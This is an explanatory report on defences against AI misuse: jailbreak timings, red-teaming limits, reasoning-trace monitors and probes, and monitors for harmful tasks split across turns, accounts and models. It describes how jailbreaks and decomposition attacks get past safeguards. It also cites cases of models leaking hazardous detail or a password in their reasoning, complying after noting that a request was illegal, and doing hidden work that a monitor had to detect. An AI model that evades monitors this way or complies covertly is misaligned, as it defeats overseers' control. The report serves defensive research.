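The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each system to answer requests for biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first system, because a publicly known technique worked, and more than 7 hours for the second, where they had to develop a new one. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

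The institute doesn't name the systems, so they may come from different companies and don't necessarily show one developer's progress. Two attacks are also very little data, though the gap is large enough to be some evidence that the second system was harder to break. If both systems had been equally hard to break, with the same constant chance of success each minute, the second attack would have had only about a 1 in 43 chance of taking at least 42 times as long as the first. This evidence would be weaker if the institute picked the two examples for their contrast.

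The institute credits the improvement to extra training, real-time monitors such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster fixes for newly found jailbreaks. Protection is still uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, describes one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Basic, widely available techniques still worked on some recent systems, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, as with BioTIER's shared gap.

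More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The UK AI Security Institute thinks robustness depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. If so, a company can't expect a more capable model to fix a weak monitor.

The report covers models released up to October 2025, so its timings don't apply to GPT-5.6, Astra or Claude Fable 5. By then the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, including seven while testing ChatGPT agent's safeguards. In February 2026, the institute reported that automated search could also find universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

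### What red-teaming can establish

One working jailbreak proves that a safeguard has a gap, but not that the answers would help anyone make a weapon. The institute found that its jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It cautions, however, that its measure of compliance doesn't capture whether a novice could use the answers.

Finding no jailbreak proves much less. Suppose that a team would need *T* hours on average to find one, with the same chance of success in every hour. The chance of finding nothing in *H* hours is then

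*P* = e^(−*H*/*T*).

A team that searches for a jailbreak for 40 hours without success can be fairly confident that finding one takes more than 13 hours on average, because a lower average would give less than a 5% chance of that result. It can't rule out an average of 40 hours, which would give the same result 37% of the time. The four private organizations that found no serious jailbreak in Astra therefore showed only that the safeguards withstood their own effort. A greater effort can still succeed, as it did against one of Anthropic's designs.

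Testers have advantages that a real attacker lacks. OpenAI let the teams testing GPT-5.6 read the safety reasoner's chain of thought, and the private teams testing Astra could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. An ordinary user sees only that no answer arrived, and has to guess whether the wording, the subject or the model's reply triggered the block. If the developer has switched off bans, testers also don't risk losing their accounts.

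The outside testers' main disadvantage is that they have less time than attackers. Before GPT-5.5's release, SecureBio had access to it for only a week, from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biology filters off to measure the model's abilities. It tested Sol's safeguards only after trusted organizations had the model. OpenAI expects a serious attacker to keep probing for weeks or months, and many people can attack a public model at once.

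No published test measures how many extra weeks attackers need when they can't see the monitor's reasoning. One person working alone would probably need more than the institute's 7 hours, since few attackers have its experts' skill. But only the first person to find a jailbreak has to spend that time. Once a technique is public, others can use it with little work, as the 10-minute result shows, unless the developer has already fixed the fault.

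## Experiments on detecting harmful help from the reasoning itself

SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute tested complete services from the outside, so their results can't show what a monitor would gain by reading the reasoning trace. Academic researchers can study this more directly because they use open-weight models, where they can read the whole trace and record the activations.

These experiments support three claims that are easy to confuse. First, a trace can contain hazardous detail that the answer leaves out. Second, a monitor can use the trace to predict a harmful answer before the model gives it. Third, a trace can reveal what the user wants the answer for, which matters most when the answer looks harmless.

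### Hazardous detail that the answer leaves out

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 reasoning models on about 41,000 prompts each, taken from public collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Two AI judges scored every reasoning trace and every answer from 1 to 5 on twenty kinds of harm. A trace or answer counted as unsafe if the judges' average score was at least 4 for any kind of harm.

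The researchers call an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer a "leak", and a harmless-looking trace followed by an unsafe answer an "escape". A monitor has to read both the trace and the answer to catch both kinds. In one leak, a user asked how to poison someone's food. The trace included reasoning about dosage and how to avoid detection, but the answer was a refusal.

Traces scored worse than answers on average for all 15 models, but the largest difference, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was only 0.028 points on the five-point scale. Most texts had low scores for most kinds of harm, so an average can hide a few serious leaks. Google and Anthropic generally return summaries of their models' reasoning, so for Gemini and Claude the judges presumably scored summaries, which may have left out some hazardous detail.

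Other work has found similar results. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier studies in which traces were safe less often than answers. *K2-V2* (2025), written by the developers of an open model, reports that when the model was told to protect a password, it sometimes wrote the password in its trace while answering correctly.

Leaks show that a trace can contain more than the answer, but they may add little to misuse monitoring. The person asking about poison had already stated the purpose, so a monitor could have flagged the message without reading the trace. A leak would be more informative after an innocent-looking question, but these collections contain mostly openly harmful requests and jailbreaks. They also test general harm, and the closest of the twenty categories to biology and chemistry is a broad one for research ethics and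 dual-use work.

### Safety filters are less accurate on traces

A monitor also has to recognise the hazardous content. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, tested existing safety filters on 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial models. About half the texts were unsafe, according to three human experts. The researchers measured F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

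Nearly every filter did worse on reasoning traces than on answers, though the size of the drop varied widely. On text from Grok 3, for example, Meta's LlamaGuard-4 filter scored 44.7% for answers and 29.3% for traces. Traces are longer than answers and often change direction, so a trace can contain an unsafe passage and still end with a safe conclusion.

The same team then trained small filters on 7,000 traces from four open models. Other AI models labelled most of this training data, but people labelled all 2,200 traces in the test set.

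| Filter | F1 on open models' traces | F1 on commercial models' traces |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | 56.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o, standard filter instructions | 76.0% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o, instructions written for traces | 87.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instructions written for traces | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| ReasoningShield, 3 billion parameters | 91.8% | 81.4% |

The trained filter did well for its size, but better instructions alone raised GPT-4o's score by 12 to 15 points. Much of the weak detection in 2025 therefore came from using filters designed for answers rather than from unreadable traces.

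By August 2026, the best filters scored almost as well on traces as on answers. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 filters on 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and answer. The texts came from two small open models and from versions of those models with their refusals suppressed. Three larger models labelled each text by majority vote, and people labelled the texts for which the models gave no usable evidence. The filters' average F1 was 75.8% for prompts, 70.5% for answers and 66.3% for traces. The best filter for traces, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 84.3% on traces and 86.1% on answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which resembles the safety reasoner in the company's biology monitor, scored 79.6% on traces and 81.4% on answers.

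In both studies, the filter read the prompt with either the trace or the answer, never both. The scores therefore measure how well it judged each kind of text, but not how many more harmful cases it would catch by reading the trace as well as the answer. Both studies also cover general harm rather than biology or chemistry specifically.

### Predicting a harmful answer

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), Chan, Yong and Bach tested whether a monitor could use a model's reasoning trace to predict the safety of its answer. Their main model was s1.1-7B, an open model that had been trained to reason but had received no further safety training. They gave it harmful prompts from three public tests, and each test's own evaluator labelled the answers as safe or unsafe. The monitor received the prompt and the trace and predicted the label.

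Some monitors read the trace as text, while a linear probe used the model's activations after the last sentence of the trace. The table gives F1 scores for identifying safe answers, which were the minority.

| Monitor | What it used | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess at the training set's rate | Nothing | 27.0% | 24.4% | 33.1% |
| ModernBERT, trained for this task | Text | 43.6% | 31.9% | 65.0% |
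| GPT-4.1-nano | Text | 52.1% | 50.9% | 55.0% |
| The test's own harmfulness classifier | Text | 51.8% | 52.0% | 58.7% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 69.1% | 71.1% | 73.7% |

Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 traces. Those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than the others, apparently because they had learned to rely on irrelevant cues such as trace length.

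The comparison somewhat favours the probe because it was trained on this exact task, whereas the harmfulness classifiers were built to detect harmful text, not to predict what comes after it. But ModernBERT, which was also trained on the task, did worse than the probe, and so did the larger GPT-4.1 with 100 examples in its instructions.

The probe's lead was smaller on some other models. On a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probe's F1 was 58.0%, against 52.4% for the best text classifier. But the text classifier scored higher, 61.1% to 54.2%, on a measure that covers every possible threshold. Chan and colleagues report F1, accuracy and this last measure, but not false positive rates, so their results can't be used to estimate false flags on real traffic.

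The probe could also make predictions before the model had finished reasoning. Its F1 rose from about 50% with none of the trace to between 75% and 80% with all of it. Text monitors scored close to 50% with the whole trace, so part of the probe's advantage probably comes from how the model represents the prompt. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes a probe whose scores help predict how safe the text still to come will be.

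Early prediction is useful for stopping a harmful answer before the user sees it, which is what OpenAI's activation classifiers are meant to do. A monitor that can wait for the answer can check it directly instead. Prediction also doesn't help with an answer that looks harmless. If the evaluator would label sound laboratory advice as safe, even a perfect predictor would give it the same label. These experiments used general harmful requests, so it is unknown whether the probe would do as well on biology or chemistry.

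### When a model mentions a danger and then refuses

The harmfulness classifiers in Chan and colleagues' test did badly partly because an alarming trace often comes before a safe answer, for instance when a model describes a hazard while deciding to refuse.

A monitor can also make the opposite mistake. In another of their examples, the model wrote in its trace that the request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, but it answered anyway. A monitor that treated the warning as evidence of safety would have missed the model's compliance.

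In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces into 16 types. A sentence such as "this activity is illegal" counts as "risk acknowledgement" if a refusal follows and as "performative safety" if harmful help follows. Even people therefore need the rest of the trace to label such a sentence, and a monitor that judges each sentence as the model writes it doesn't have the rest yet.

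Kakkar and colleagues found that the monitors they tested became much less accurate as the categories became finer, and that training on the labelled sentences improved them substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied nearly all the labels, after people had labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces. The researchers kept only traces that an earlier project had rated harmful or partly harmful. Their data can therefore be used to train a monitor to recognise a warning that the model then ignores, but not to measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag a trace that leads to a proper refusal.

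Other results on false alarms are mixed. In *TRACE*, YuFeng-XGuard-8B missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe ones. For answers, it missed 10.6% and wrongly flagged 14.8%. At the 15.8% rate, the hypothetical service with a million conversations would get about 158,000 false flags. The rate on real traffic is probably much lower, since more than half of the test's prompts were unsafe. Wu and colleagues don't give a separate rate for traces that end in a refusal.

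*ReasoningShield* defines a trace that rejects a harmful request as safe and trains its filter to apply that definition. Human reviewers checked the filter's explanations for 80 safe traces and found none that wrongly claimed a risk. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of such errors could still be almost 4%.

If a false alarm of this kind blocks the response, the user loses a refusal that was probably worth reading and may have offered a safer alternative. Flagging the conversation for human review may still be worthwhile when the trace describes a real hazard before refusing, because the user may try again. When a trace is hazardous, a monitor that also reads the answer could send the conversation to review if the answer is a refusal and block the answer if it gives harmful help.

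### Why single words mislead a probe

Probes have a similar problem with alarming words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in biology and chemistry in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. Their probes used activations from the user's message and the model's response, not from a reasoning trace. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, started from the probe design Anthropic had published for its Constitutional Classifiers.

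In training, that design gives most weight to the 16-token windows with the highest average scores. The probe can therefore learn to rely on an easy clue such as a pathogen's name, and a few high scores are enough to produce a flag. Legitimate experts and novelists use the same names. In one example, the older probe flagged a science fiction writer's request for believable names for invented diseases because the suggestions resembled real ones.

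He and colleagues made two changes. First, they trained the probe on the average of the eight highest windows:

*z* = (1/*K*) Σ *z̄*ₜ, with *K* = 8,

where *z̄*ₜ is the average score of the 16 tokens ending at position *t*, and the sum covers the *K* highest windows. For an exchange to count as harmful, several windows have to score highly. Four windows worked less well, as did 16, which brought in too much weak evidence.

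Second, they penalised the probe in training when its scores were uneven within a harmless exchange, so that it would learn not to give a high score because of a single word. They did not apply this penalty to harmful exchanges because real evidence of harm can be scattered, for instance between an initial request and a later follow-up.

The first change averages the eight highest-scoring windows, but a single token with an extreme score could account for all eight, because the windows overlap and one such token raises 16 of them. Averaging still produced most of the improvement in biology.

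The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The table uses a stricter version that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and weights the lowest rates most heavily. The first row shows a design from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

| Probe, biology tests | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
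|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini design | 56.5% | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| Earlier Anthropic design | 65.4% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| Average of the eight highest windows | 78.8% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| The same, with the penalty for uneven scores | 82.2% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

He and colleagues report that recall improved by 35.55% at a false positive rate of 1%. This figure is probably in percentage points, since the 16.80% improvement they also report is the difference between two scores in the Llama column. Even a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 false flags in a million conversations, so a probe like this would need a second stage to check its results.

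The biology scores average two very different tests. One compares about 7,000 red-teaming attacks with 11,000 harmless everyday chats. On Llama, the new probe scored 96.0% on this test and the Gemini design 93.4%. The other test uses only biology conversations, some of which break the policy. On that test, the new probe scored 68.3% and the Gemini design 19.6%. A monitor can therefore score well when the harmless examples are everyday chats and still be poor at separating dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

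In chemistry, the new probe improved on the earlier design by only 2 to 3 points. He and colleagues trained the new probe on synthetic questions and tested it on 895 red-teaming attacks and several sets of harmless science questions. On Llama, it scored 99.9% when the harmless examples were exam questions, but 68.0% when they were chemistry questions from real chatbot users.

The study also compares the activation probe with a text classifier, a version of Llama trained to read the same exchanges and answer yes or no. The classifier scored 82.4% in biology, almost the same as the probe, and 66.4% in chemistry, well below the probe. It added about 90 million parameters to Llama, while the probe had 262,000.

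Both approaches remained vulnerable to alarming words. When the researchers put 64 alarming biology terms into 448 plainly innocent requests, such as crossword clues and email corrections, the text classifier and all the probes did worse than on the main tests. The new probe beat the earlier Anthropic design by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3, but it wasn't the best of the group.

The new probe also failed on questions about a computer game in which players spread a disease, and it became less reliable in long conversations between experts. Sustained technical discussion produces the kind of agreement across a passage that the probe treats as evidence of harm. Reasoning traces on pathogens are also likely to be long and full of technical terms, even when the model is about to refuse. A developer would need to test the probe on refusals before using it on traces.

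### Does the trace reveal the user's purpose?

*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) used chemistry data with labels that more closely reflect the user's purpose. Each of about 50,000 synthetic conversations is labeled for whether the user wants help causing chemical harm. A model wrote the conversations based on Anthropic's published constitution for chemical weapons, using invented users who could plausibly have good or bad intentions.

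But the conversations don't test the hard case, where a monitor has to infer why the user asked. The instructions for generating them were to avoid grey areas, and in the harmful conversations the model always gives the harmful help, so a monitor can often recognise these from the answer. The conversations also contain no reasoning traces.

The labels also don't quite match the policy in the monitor's instructions. Under that policy, the monitor should flag any conversation about obtaining, producing or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, or about getting around controls on them, whatever the user's purpose. Like OpenAI's rule for high-risk dual-use work, this policy would flag a legitimate researcher along with an attacker.

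Martin and Roger mainly studied whether a monitor trained on one policy could apply another. They trained Qwen3 models to answer one classification question, then tested them on new ones. On a test about dangerous actions by AI agents, models trained on requests for harmful hacking help improved 75% as much as models trained directly on that task. Such transfer could help in biology, where real examples of misuse are scarce and hazardous to share.

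However, the monitor trained on hacking also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation when it was instructed to flag only cyberattacks. It had learned a broader idea of harm than the policy described. When the researchers asked it whether the user was French, it still tended to answer yes if the request was for harmful hacking. Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both faults. Biology monitors need to follow their instructions closely, because policies allow some help with pathogens and forbid other help that looks similar.

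The study includes a test on reasoning traces about biology, but the monitor's task was to detect misalignment. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had told models to work secretly on a maths problem while answering a biology question, and the monitor had to detect the hidden maths from the question and the trace. Martin and Roger removed any trace in which Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't find the maths even when told what to look for, so the test left out the hardest cases. Training the monitor on film reviews also improved its results surprisingly well, which they attribute partly to how poorly calibrated it was before training. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect a user with a dangerous biology project.

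*HarmThoughts* has two labels for sentences about the user's purpose. "Intent assessment" covers sentences in which the model considers what the user probably wants without settling on a justification for helping. "Intent rationalization" covers sentences in which the model attributes a benign motive to the user to justify helping. The second could be a useful warning sign, especially if the user never offered that motive. A monitor could compare the motive in the trace with what the user wrote.

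These labels describe how the model reasons, not whether it judges the user's purpose correctly. The prompts come from benchmarks, so there is no real user's purpose to check the trace against. The data also cover harm in general rather than focusing on biology and chemistry.

Some research outside misuse suggests that a model may notice something relevant and leave it out of its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open reasoning models with misleading hints. When a trace acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer did not mention it 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged it. If models treat suspicious details in a request the same way, a monitor that reads traces would have access to suspicions that are missing from the answers. But a misleading hint is quite different from a suspicious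 request, and safety training may affect what a model writes about each.

A direct test would use dual-use biology questions from users whom the researchers know to be either legitimate or dangerous, with answers that look equally harmless for both groups. One monitor would read the conversation and the answer, and another would also read the trace. If the second monitor caught more dangerous users at the same false positive rate, the difference would show how much the trace adds. The test would need to include dangerous users who give away small clues and others who lie convincingly, because the trace might not help equally with both.

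Labelling such a test would be difficult. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) says that extending its probes to biological weapons will require suitable training data, clear policies and separate evaluations. Its current labels come from a language model judge. For dual-use biology, a cover story that fools the monitor would also fool a judge that sees only the conversation, so the labels would have to come from how the experimenters set up each user.

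## Experiments on requests split across turns, accounts and models

In most experiments on reasoning traces, the monitor checks one request and the model's response to it. A user who splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, a method called decomposition, may never make a request that reveals the whole task. Researchers have built monitors that look for split tasks across a conversation, an account or several accounts, but have tested them mainly on hacking and other computer misuse. Only one of the studies below uses biology questions.

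### A task in three parts

Suppose a harmful task needs three parts, each of which has many ordinary uses. A user asks for them on different days, in separate conversations, and then combines the answers without the model. If the policy permits each part, a monitor that checks one turn at a time is correct to allow all three requests, and the user still gets everything the task needs.

The reasoning trace doesn't help here, because the model works on B without A or C in its context. If the user asks for all three parts in one conversation, the trace may mention the combination, but a monitor that reads the whole conversation could also detect it without the trace.

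A longer record of each account's requests can help a monitor flag fewer honest users. In a hypothetical service with a million honest users, 2% of them ask for each of three parts, independently of the other parts, and ten attackers ask for all three. A monitor that flags everyone who asks for part A flags 20,000 honest users along with the ten attackers. A monitor that flags only accounts that have asked for all three parts flags about 8 honest users (1,000,000 × 0.02³) and the ten attackers, so more than half of its flags are right.

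If we add 500 specialists whose jobs require all three parts, only 10 of the 518 flags are correct, or about 2%. The monitor catches none of the attackers if they use a separate account for each part.

A user can also send the parts of a request to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that people could misuse a combination of models even when each was safe on its own. Combinations succeeded much more often than either model alone on tasks such as writing manipulative tweets and code with security holes. The researchers concluded that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a malicious output.

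### Judging each message separately

For the biology experiment in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 questions that safety-trained models usually refused and weaker models could not answer. They then tested whether a monitor could tell prompts derived from these questions from harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from an existing set of questions that leading models almost always answer. Because these were also about hazardous subjects, the test was harder than separating dangerous biology from everyday chat.

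Llama Guard 3, a publicly available safety filter, had an AUROC of 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split requests (0.5 is no better than guessing). After training on a fifth of the prompts, it reached 0.89 on jailbreaks but only 0.76 on split requests. A real developer would rarely have such a good sample of an attacker's prompts.

A perfect score on the divided requests may not be possible. Prompts counted as harmful because of the question they came from, and some may be no different from what an honest student would ask.

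### Reading the whole conversation

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on conversations between a user and an AI agent with tools. The harmful tasks took three to thirteen requests, typically seven. A single language model wrote the agent's messages and simulated the results of its tools. Each monitor gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10, and the researchers set thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations.

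They also checked whether the first flag came on time, meaning between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the overall task. The table gives results for one monitoring model with different inputs and instructions. The two columns can use different thresholds.

| What the monitor read and judged | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
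| Whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations selected from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| User and tool messages so far, with a 2025 prompt | 94.4% | 13.6% |

The last row uses a prompt from *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a 2025 paper by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues. In a re-test by Pramod and colleagues, the prompt detected nearly as many harmful conversations as the best monitor but usually raised the alarm too early.

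The monitor that read only the latest message missed about 22% of cases, while the one that read the whole conversation missed 4%. The first monitor still did surprisingly well, perhaps because the agent had seen the whole conversation and usually began its messages with some written reasoning, which could have included context from earlier messages. If so, a reasoning trace might similarly give a monitor context it would otherwise lack within a conversation. But the researchers didn't compare monitors with and without the agent's reasoning.

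Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. An early flag is a problem if it interrupts legitimate work, but in biology a developer would often welcome one. Of the 21 early flags examined, many concerned preparatory steps, and only one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation.

Even when the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations with most of the models tested. The researchers count these flags as false positives, though a misuse team might still want a record of them.

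The 10% limit on false flags would be far too loose for real traffic. The conversations are also synthetic, and Pramod and colleagues caution that good results don't show that the monitor is robust to deliberate evasion.

### Keeping a record of the account

A monitor can't read everything a heavy user has written each time a new message arrives. Brown and colleagues (2025) first gave the monitor only the most recent prompts, but this failed when harmless prompts displaced the harmful ones. They then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, chosen from as many as 400, and asked a model to judge them together.

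This raised Llama Guard's AUROC on split requests from 0.76 to 0.79. A larger general model, Llama 3 70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because it was better at recognising a pattern across prompts.

When one prompt in 100 was harmful and the monitor had to catch 90% of cases, judging prompts separately gave a precision of 1.5%, barely better than the 1% from flagging everything. Using the account record gave 13.0%, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the first counts prompts and the second counts users. With one harmful prompt in 1,000, the figures were 0.3% and 13.9%. Unlike judging prompts separately, using the account record didn't lose precision when harmful prompts were rarer, but about six of every seven of its flags were still wrong.

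Giving a model a longer record can make it miss attacks. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three ways of presenting many sessions to a model that judged whether they contained an attack. Most of the attacks concerned data theft and the manipulation of companies' AI agents. A second set contained sessions reworded to look innocent individually.

| What the judge read | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms on difficult harmless cases |
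|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| All sessions in full | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The longest record filled less than 15% of the judge's input limit, so the judge never had to discard anything. On the reworded set, the judge used the full record to catch five of the twelve attacks that the separate checks had missed. However, it also missed six that those checks had caught, apparently because so much of the record looked routine.

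Azarafrooz, who works for a security company, describes the numbers as directional, which is fair for such a small test. The 95% confidence interval is 54% to 86% for 19 attacks out of 26, and 32% to 68% for 13 out of 26.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose recording what a user has obtained instead of keeping suspicious messages. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. After every session, a model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which components they supplied. The system then combines the marks:

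*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ,

where *v*ⱼ is the list of yes-or-no marks for session *j*, and ∨ means that a component counts as obtained if any session supplied it. A user who received A in one session and C in another has the record (yes, no, yes). Harmless sessions can't erase these marks. The system flags the account when it holds a set share of the components of any attack.

On 336 test cases, a detector that read each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks with 96.2% precision. Magnet caught 75.0%, and its reported F1 of 84.0% implies a precision of about 95%. A detector that selected the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions caught 72.0%, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions. Magnet had a clearer advantage when the record contained many copies of one session. With 25 copies, it caught 66% of attacks, while the message selector caught 43%.

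The test favoured Magnet in two ways. First, the attacks concerned phishing and an improvised weapon, and Magnet can detect only attacks whose components experts have already listed. Second, much of the harmless material came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so the result doesn't show how Magnet would treat a specialist. A virology laboratory could collect most of the components on a biological list for legitimate work, like the 500 specialists in the invented example.

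Like OpenAI's policy on high-risk dual-use work, Magnet ignores the user's stated purpose, so an honest researcher can't remove suspicion by explaining the work. Adding the reasoning trace to the record could make the record less accurate, by counting details that the model withheld as information the user has.

### Linking several accounts

An attacker can get around per-account records by using several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues studied this with hacking tasks in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). At modest false positive rates, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly all attacks split within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

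In a 2025 espionage campaign against about thirty targets, the attackers divided their work into tasks that looked like ordinary defensive security. Anthropic identified the operation by linking evidence from separate sessions of its coding agent.

The researchers' monitor looks for similar links automatically.

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system places the request in a group with similar requests from other accounts.
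3. If the request is suspicious enough, or the group has gathered enough moderately suspicious material, another model reads the evidence together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Because few requests reach the last step, about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, this system caught 81% to 87% of attacks and refused something in about 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% of attacks at a false positive rate of 2.7%. At a hundred to one, the new system caught 85% at a false positive rate of 4.3%, while the standard monitor caught as many only at 9.0%.

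Linking accounts roughly halved wrongful refusals, but these refusals became more frequent as ordinary traffic grew, and a real service would have far more ordinary traffic than the experiment did. An attack counted as caught if the system refused any of its harmful requests, so the attacker may have obtained several parts before the refusal.

Six red-teamers then attacked the system for two months, with full access to its scores and groups. They found that evidence from one attack could end up in several groups, and that ambiguous material stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues used both findings to improve the final design. The system also unexpectedly caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because attackers reused variants of the same technique from different accounts.

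It is unclear whether grouping would work as well for biology. The method relies on similarity between the parts of an attack, but a biological project may combine questions from several disciplines, and each question may look more like those many honest laboratories ask than like the rest of the project.

### What each scope costs

The table compares the three main scopes of monitoring.

| Scope | What it can see | Computing cost | Likely false alarms | Data needed |
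|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | One request and its answer | One short check per message | Innocent questions with alarming words | Nothing after the check |
| Conversation | How requests build on each other | Repeated reading, or a running summary | Long technical discussions, refused requests | The conversation while it lasts |
| Account | Work spread over weeks | A stored record and further checks | Specialists who need every part | A record linked to one user |

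A monitor that rereads the whole conversation each time a message arrives can process far more text than a turn-level monitor, which reads each message once. For *n* messages of equal length, it reads *n*(*n* + 1)/2 messages in total instead of *n*. With 50 messages, that is 1,275 instead of 50. Reusing earlier computation reduces the extra work in practice.

An activation probe avoids most of the repeated reading. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a small recurrent classifier, which carries information forward from one token to the next. In hacking tests, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor based on a large language model detected 72.7%. Both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts. With 64 simultaneous users, the classifier slowed the monitored model's output by only 0.6%, but it needed an extra graphics processor.

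Privacy is a bigger obstacle at the account level. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and that description fits better as the monitor's scope widens. A turn-level monitor can discard a message after checking it, but an account-level monitor has to store some information about every user, and nearly all users are honest.

The record may also need to be kept for months, because OpenAI expects attackers to keep probing for that long. If Anthropic deleted everything after its required 30 days, a monitor could miss the beginning of the probing.

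A compact record like Magnet's would contain less of what users wrote, but a note that a named person has obtained three of the five components of a weapon is still highly sensitive. A reviewer also couldn't check that note without the original text. A system that links accounts raises a further concern, because it can refuse one person's request partly on the basis of what strangers have written.

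Account monitoring also depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same person. In 2025, Brown and colleagues suggested stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts more expensive. These checks would also require honest users to hand over more personal information.

### What no single developer can see

If a user gets A from one company and B from another, each company has a record of only one part. Neither could reconstruct the task, however good its monitor or however long it kept its data. To detect the split request, the companies would have to share information about their users, which would further reduce users' privacy. Isak and Dressman used only one family of models in each attack, and they expect attacks using several families to succeed more often.

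The user could also do C on a downloaded open-weight model. The developer then receives no messages and has no account to ban. The developer can train the model to refuse, but Brown and colleagues note that others can undo this with modest further training. Even if the developer publishes a monitor with the model, the user can leave it off.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defends the model's release on the basis of marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds to what is already available. The company rates Beam as "Limited" for biological and chemical weapons because it judges that Beam gives attackers no material advantage over comparable open-weight models.

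Beam itself correctly answered 61% of questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. This was the highest score among 13 open models, though four others were within about a point. A score of 31% would beat the median expert. On a virology test, Beam scored 52% and experts scored 21.1%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI treats as High capability in biology, scored only slightly higher on a similar test.

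The two companies can reach such different ratings partly because OpenAI's High threshold concerns what a model could help a novice do, while Reflection asks what its model adds to other open models. By Reflection's standard, a very capable model can still receive a low rating if other open models are just as capable.

Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user accounted for about 85% of that group's points.

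The company concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial is weak evidence for this because both groups used AI, so it can't show how either model compares with working without AI. Each group also had only ten people. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, but the true share who would make some progress could be as high as about 45%. If the version of Beam they used still refused dangerous requests, the trial also provides little evidence about a copy without refusal training.

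The marginal-risk argument has force. If an equally capable model is already on people's computers, withholding Beam wouldn't take that ability away. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of models could add a great deal in total even if each adds little to the one before.

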